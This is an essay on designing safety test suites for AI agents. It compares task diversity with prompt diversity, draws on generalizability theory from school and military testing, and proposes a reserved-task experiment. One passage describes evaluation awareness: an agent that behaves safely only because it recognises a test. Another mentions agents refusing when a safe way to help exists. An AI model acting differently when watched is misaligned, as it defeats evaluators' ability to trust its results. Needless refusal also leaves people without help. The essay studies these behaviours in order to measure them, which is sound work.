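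An automated scoring program raises the same problem, because it acts as a single rater. The finding that the choice of rater hardly affects scores comes from tests with detailed marking rules and trained raters. Brennan notes that studies from 1912 and 1913 found that teachers gave widely different grades to the same essays and geometry answers. There is less reason to be confident in model judges. The choice of judge was the largest source of variance in Messing's analysis of AILuminate, so an evaluator who copied the schools and used one rater could save money where spending is most needed.

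### What pupils can do and what models will do

Examiners can write new tasks each year, and teachers who coach their classes usually know only the general style of the questions, whereas a model's training data may include the exact text of a published safety test. The test's items then don't resemble a random sample of the requests the model will receive, and a decision study based on them can give the wrong answer however carefully the researchers estimated the variance components. New, unpublished items solve this problem if the training data included only particular prompts, but not if the developer trained the model on that type of task in general.

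Exams also differ from safety tests in that they measure what people can do, so it helps that a pupil or a rifleman knows someone is watching and tries to do well. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, remarks that a soldier who can "fake" a task in a performance test has shown that he or she can perform it. Similarly, an agent that protects confidential files only because it recognises the test has shown that it can protect them, but the evaluator wants to know whether it will do so outside the test. Evaluation awareness is therefore a much greater threat to a safety test than exam nerves or extra effort are to a school test.

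### Ranking pupils and measuring one model

School tests often rank pupils, but a safety claim is often about one model's harm rate. That rate is an absolute estimate, so it shifts when the test includes tasks that are hard for everyone. This makes little difference in the California data, where differences in task difficulty account for only about 13% of the error in an absolute score based on one task and one rater.

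Differences in task difficulty can cause much of the error in an absolute score. Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995), in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics*, studied an American assessment meant to judge pupils against a fixed standard. In one set of eighth-grade tasks, more than half of the error in an absolute score came from effects that would cancel in a ranking, mainly differences in difficulty. The set had at most four tasks, so the estimate is rough. Safety tests may be similar, because some situations, such as a vague request to summarise a file full of private details, probably make most agents leak more private information.

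The target of 0.80 doesn't carry over to a single model either, because reliability depends on how much the people taking the test differ. In the variance components that Linn and colleagues published, two sets of fourth-grade tasks had similar amounts of error per task. With two raters, one set would need about eight tasks to reach 0.80 and the other about 24, because the pupils who took the first set differed more in overall ability. Since a single model has no group to differ from, an evaluator who wants to know its harm rate should set a target for the standard error instead, and cannot use the task counts recommended in the school and military studies.

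Testing a single model also makes it harder to carry out the theory's first step, which is to estimate how much performance varies. In the California study, 120 pupils each attempted five tasks, which gave 600 combinations of pupil and task. One model tested on five task types gives only five harm rates. If harm rates were roughly normally distributed, an estimate of their variance from ten task types would have a standard error of about 47% of its value, even without noise from prompts or runs. With a hundred task types, this would fall to 14%. Real harm rates are often close to zero with a few high exceptions, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

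Pooling results from many models, as educational tests do with pupils, would give a steadier estimate of how much scores vary between tasks. The estimate would apply to the model being evaluated only if that model's scores vary about as much as the others' do. They might vary much more if its developer trained it well on some types of task and neglected others.

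## How to test the two kinds of diversity against each other

Researchers could compare the two kinds of diversity directly, without relying on variance estimates, by building one suite with varied tasks and another with varied prompts, then checking which better predicts behaviour that neither suite sampled. A search of research preprints, but not company reports or news, found no safety study that does this with suites of equal cost. Researchers have tried parts of the experiment on capability tests.

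Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, analysed the results of 37 models on HELM, a suite with 16 core tests such as question answering and summarising. They redrew the suite at random 1,000 times. Redrawing the tests often changed the ranking of the models, while redrawing the questions within tests seldom did, and using only a tenth of the questions gave nearly the same ranking. This favours task diversity, but the study didn't compare the two kinds of diversity at equal cost, because HELM has about 65,000 questions and only 16 tests. Seven of those tests are forms of question answering, which would count as one task type here.

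Perlitz and colleagues compared prompts while holding the number of calls equal. HELM asks each question three times, each time with a different set of worked examples. Asking more questions once each, with the sets of examples mixed among them, gave more reliable results for the same number of calls.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, withheld whole families of related benchmarks and tested how well other benchmarks predicted model rankings on them. Using all the other available benchmarks from a pool of 148, rather than ten well-known ones, raised the average rank correlation with the withheld benchmarks from 0.80 to 0.84. The larger set contained both more results and more kinds of test, so the gain can't be credited to diversity alone.

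### Replaying agent benchmarks

The closest precedent, *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026), shows how to compare many possible suites without running each one. It starts from public records of which tasks each agent passed. The records come from two versions of SWE-bench, where agents repair real software; AppWorld, where they operate apps through code; and tau-bench, where they serve customers using tools.

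For each pair of agents, Huang used the complete record to determine whether agent A beat agent B by more than a chosen margin. He then shuffled the tasks, revealed only some of them and checked whether this partial record supported the same conclusion. For SWE-bench and AppWorld, he used 500 shuffles per pair. Under his main decision rule, he resampled the revealed tasks and drew a conclusion only if at least 95% of the resamples supported it. Otherwise, he left the comparison unresolved.

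The rule also requires the revealed tasks to cover every task group: every code repository in SWE-bench, every combination of dataset split and difficulty in AppWorld, and every customer-service domain in tau-bench. Each group must contribute at least its proportional share, rounded down, and never less than one task. For example, if an evaluator reveals 30 of 300 tasks, those 30 must include at least six from a repository with 60 tasks and at least one from a repository with five.

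Huang counts a partial test as sufficient if wrong conclusions in either direction occur in at most 5% of the cases where they are possible, at most 5% of cases reach a conclusion without the required coverage, and at most 25% of cases stay unresolved. The table shows the smallest share of tasks that is sufficient for each of three margins of victory.

| Benchmark | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
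|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | None up to 95% | 55% | 35% |

The main obstacle on SWE-bench was unresolved comparisons rather than wrong conclusions. With a quarter of the tasks, both versions met the error and coverage targets for detecting any lead, but 56% of comparisons on Lite and 94% on Verified remained unresolved. Reporting only the error rate would have made these small tests look much more useful than they were.

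The result is partly due to the strict rule. When Huang let each repository fall one task short of its share, 75% of the tasks were enough on Lite. The resampling also treats the revealed tasks as a sample from an endless supply, so a near tie can remain unresolved even when only 15 of Lite's 300 tasks are still hidden.

These benchmarks measure capability, not safety, and SWE-bench's repositories all belong to one task type, software repair. Huang also predicts the outcome of a fixed set of tasks and makes no claim about new ones. A safety experiment could reuse the replay method and the coverage checks, but it would have to compare its suites with results on reserved task types.

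### Building a pool and reserving part of it

To run the experiment on office agents, researchers first need a pool large enough to supply very different suites, such as 500 task types with 40 items each. Published benchmarks are a poor source for the task types. *SoSBench* (2025), a test of harmful scientific requests, notes that safety benchmarks usually sort prompts by risk or subject and that there is little precedent for sorting them by task. When a model sorted SoSBench's prompts by task, 61.2% asked for either writing intended for misuse or instructions and procedures.

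The researchers also write 13 wording templates and reserve three. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) suggests that the remaining ten should be enough to draw from. In that study, models judged whether images were safe. Averaging over three wordings gave about 60% of the improvement available from 15, seven gave 83%, and ten were about as good as 15. Wording may affect agents' behaviour differently from image classification, so the researchers should check in a pilot whether ten is enough.

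Next, the researchers hold out 100 of the 500 task types, along with everything derived from them, because near-copies on both sides of the split would make prediction look easier than it is. *SameFact* (2026), a safety benchmark with 600 test cases, labels each case with one of 43 template families, which would let researchers keep each family on one side of the split. If they can get deployment records, they hold those out too and replay the recorded requests, as in deployment simulation.

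To fairly test a method that chooses tasks using earlier models' results, researchers must also withhold whole families of models. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained a program to predict scores on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. It explained over 95% of the variance in randomly withheld scores, but 86% when they withheld whole model families and whole tasks together. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found large differences between families. In one set of benchmarks, results on five explained 87% of the variance in the remaining scores for one withheld family and 32% for another.

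### Drawing suites of equal size

The researchers run every agent on the pool once, save the results and draw all the suites from them. Each agent needs 20,000 runs to cover every item in one randomly assigned template, and another 18,000 to cover four items per type in the other nine templates. With eight agents, the total is 304,000 runs, about five times as many as in *AgentCIScope*, not counting runs for the reserved templates or deployment records. A team with less money could start with 60 task types, reserve 20 and compare suites of 200 calls.

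Each suite below uses 400 calls. The last column gives the typical error that the variance formula predicts from the invented components in the earlier worked example, assuming no shared template effect.

| Task types | Items per type | Wordings per item | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 1 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 5.7 points |
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 3.0 points |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 points |

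Comparing the two suites with ten task types separates the effect of more items from the effect of more wordings. The researchers should also build two versions of the 400-type suite, one using a single template throughout and one with all ten templates assigned at random, to measure the shared template effect.

The researchers repeat the procedure a few hundred times, choosing a new set of 100 reserved types each time. If the reserve were fixed and its types happened to draw harmful responses unusually often, every suite could appear to underestimate the harm rate. Even a good reserve is a sample with its own error, so suites will differ from it by more than their own error. With the components above, the typical gap would be 5.9 points for ten types with 40 items and 2.3 points for 400 types. The researchers can estimate the reserve's share of this gap from the variation between its task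 types and subtract it.

### What to measure

*Error in the harm rate* is the difference between a suite's estimate and the rate in the reserved results. Researchers should report its direction as well as its size, because a suite that usually underestimates harm is more dangerous than one that overestimates it as often as it underestimates it. They should also calculate the error separately for new items of known types, reserved wordings, reserved task types and deployment records. A suite with many wordings might predict reserved wordings well and reserved task types badly, and a single average would hide this.

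*Coverage of the confidence interval* is the share of draws in which a suite's 95% interval contains the reserved rate, after allowing for the reserve's own uncertainty. (This differs from Huang's coverage, which concerns task groups.) In the worked example, an evaluator who treated 400 calls from ten task types as independent would report a margin of about three points, and that interval would contain the true rate only about 40% of the time. An interval calculated from the differences between task types would better reflect the uncertainty, but with only ten types it would be wide and unstable.

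*Correlation of model rankings* measures how closely a suite's ranking of the agents matches the ranking from the reserved results. With eight agents, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, about a third of the time. Researchers can judge how high a correlation is achievable by splitting the reserved types in half and correlating the rankings from the two halves. If the halves correlate at only 0.6, then 0.55 is a good result for a suite.

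*Share of reserved failures found* requires a list of the kinds of failure in the reserved results, such as sending medical details to someone outside the company. A kind counts as found if it appears in at least one of the suite's runs. Each reserved prompt needs repeated runs, because a single run can miss occasional failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) tried a broad set of prompts three times each at temperature zero. All the models scored well, and several had no failures on a large majority of prompts, but repeated attempts at identical prompts still produced some failures.

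Researchers should count distinct kinds of failure, not failed runs. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) replayed 824 attempts by an airline service agent at 70 scenarios. Its method directs new attempts towards scenarios that have already failed or seem likely to, giving most weight to serious failures such as irreversible actions. With 50 attempts, it reached 86% of the highest possible score, compared with 25% for spreading attempts evenly. But the score counts every failed attempt, so finding the same failure five times adds five times as much as finding it once. This score suits an evaluator who wants many examples of serious failures, but it doesn't show that concentrating attempts reveals more kinds of failure.

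### Which results would settle the question

Before running anything, the researchers should decide how large a difference matters, for example a fifth less error on reserved task types. They would have good evidence that task diversity helps if error fell by at least that much when the suite grew from ten task types to 40, and again from 40 to 400, with similar improvements on deployment records. An improvement on reserved types alone would show only that the suite predicts results on other types written by the same team.

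Prompt diversity would have the advantage if the suites with ten types predicted results on reserved types about as well as the other suites did and found at least as many kinds of failure. This could happen if an agent is about equally careful in everything it does, or if failures are so rare that finding them takes many attempts at each type. Comparing the two ten-type suites would then show whether to add items or wordings. If the suite with ten wordings per item did better only on reserved wordings, evaluators should add wordings when they expect phrasing to change and new items otherwise.

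A mixture of the two kinds of diversity would be best if 40 types with ten items each had the lowest error, or if different suites did best on different outcomes. For instance, the 400-type suite might estimate the harm rate most accurately, while the 40-type suite found a larger number of rare failures. If rotating templates improved the 400-type suite more than any change in the number of types did, evaluators should vary tasks and wordings together.

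If all the suites predict reserved task types well but deployment records badly, the likely cause is something the suites share, such as the simulated office, and neither kind of diversity would fix it.

### Cost, difficulty and judges

Suites with equal numbers of calls can differ greatly in price. If each prompt costs one unit and setting up a task type costs 100, a suite with ten types and 40 prompts each costs 1,400 units, while one with 400 types and one prompt each costs 40,400. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison at equal total cost. With 4,400 units, an evaluator could have 10 types with 340 prompts each, 40 types with 10 each, or 43 types with one each. The predicted errors are 5.5, 3.0 and 4.3 points, so the suite with 40 types should be the most accurate. Researchers don't need a pool with 340 prompts per type to test this, because going from 40 to 340 barely reduces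 the predicted error.

Runs also vary in price, since some agent tasks take far more steps than others. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) considered price when choosing test items and cut token costs roughly tenfold while still estimating models' abilities well. Choosing by price alone is risky. In Huang's replay of tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set, but it never met the coverage rule and led to some wrong conclusions about which agent was better.

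New task types may also be harder than old ones, and an agent that fails at a task can look safe, as on AgentHarm. Drawing all the suites at random from one pool gives them the same average difficulty, but comparing agents still requires a separate measure of ability. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of phone-using agents, measures ability on 7,168 ordinary steps unrelated to safety. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) scores refusals separately and finds that agents with similarly low rates of unsafe behaviour can differ substantially in how often they refuse when a safe way to help exists.

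The researchers could repeat their analysis using only runs in which the agent got far enough to cause harm. They should report the result alongside the harm rate across all runs, because the restriction also removes runs in which a cautious agent sensibly stopped early.

Judge errors can look like differences between task types. Suppose an agent never leaks, but the judge wrongly reports a leak in 1% of chat tasks and 9% of file tasks. The measured rates would differ by eight percentage points, and the experiment would overstate the value of adding task types. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle text and images, individual model judges sometimes ranked task types differently from people, but the combined scores of three judges gave the same ranking as people.

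People should therefore check a random sample of the judge's verdicts from every broad group of task types, to estimate its error rate in each. Human labels are not fully reliable either. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, pairs of annotators agreed on 83.1% of judgements about needless refusal but only 75.6% of those about progress on the task.

### Measuring diversity in text and behaviour

A suite with 400 nominal task types may contain far fewer distinct ones, particularly if a model generated them. Human review catches only some of the duplicates. Petrova and Burden had people check every machine-generated scenario and rate 100 of them for qualities such as plausibility and clarity. A reviewer who reads scenarios one at a time can reject those that are implausible but may not notice when one repeats another in different words.

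Lin and Lin's weighting method gives a way to measure repetition in text. They convert each benchmark's description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate how similar every pair is, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The effective number of benchmarks is:

effective number = Σᵢ 1/(Σⱼ sᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between descriptions i and j, and each description has a similarity of 1 with itself. Ten unrelated descriptions give an effective number of 10, and ten identical ones give 1. Eight copies of one description and two unrelated ones give 3. Applying the formula to the descriptions of the 400 task types would give an estimate of how many types are distinct.

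However, similar text can produce different behaviour. The cases in each *SameFact* pair differ in only one fact, which determines whether the proposed action is safe, so a measure of text similarity would treat them as nearly identical. Cases that read differently, such as a salary leak and a travel-booking leak, may also depend on the same weakness.

Researchers can measure behaviour by comparing many models' results on each pair of items. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, use mutual information, which is zero when the result on one item gives no information about the result on the other. Their method chooses items that each help to predict the total score but overlap little with one another. Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, select the items on which models' responses differ most, and argue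 that the items don't need to be diverse. On MMLU, their method cut the computation needed for testing by 99.3% and predicted the full score to within about one percentage point.

These methods need care when failures are rare. If no model fails on either of two items, their mutual information is zero, so they look distinct even though they may be copies. Separately, an evaluator who kept only items on which the models' results differ could drop a task on which every agent leaks, and that task may be the most dangerous in the suite.

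A simpler check is to measure how closely results agree within each family of items. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) does this for six benchmarks that combine text and images. It removes the effect of the safe or unsafe label, then calculates the correlation between scores for items built from the same situation, such as the same image or question. This correlation is the same kind as ρ in the design effect. If the office agents' results correlate strongly across several supposedly different task types, the researchers should treat those types as one family and recalculate the suite's effective size.

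Researchers should measure both text diversity and behavioural diversity for every suite they draw, then check which one predicts error on the reserved task types. If only behavioural diversity does, rewriting scenarios until they look different would waste money.
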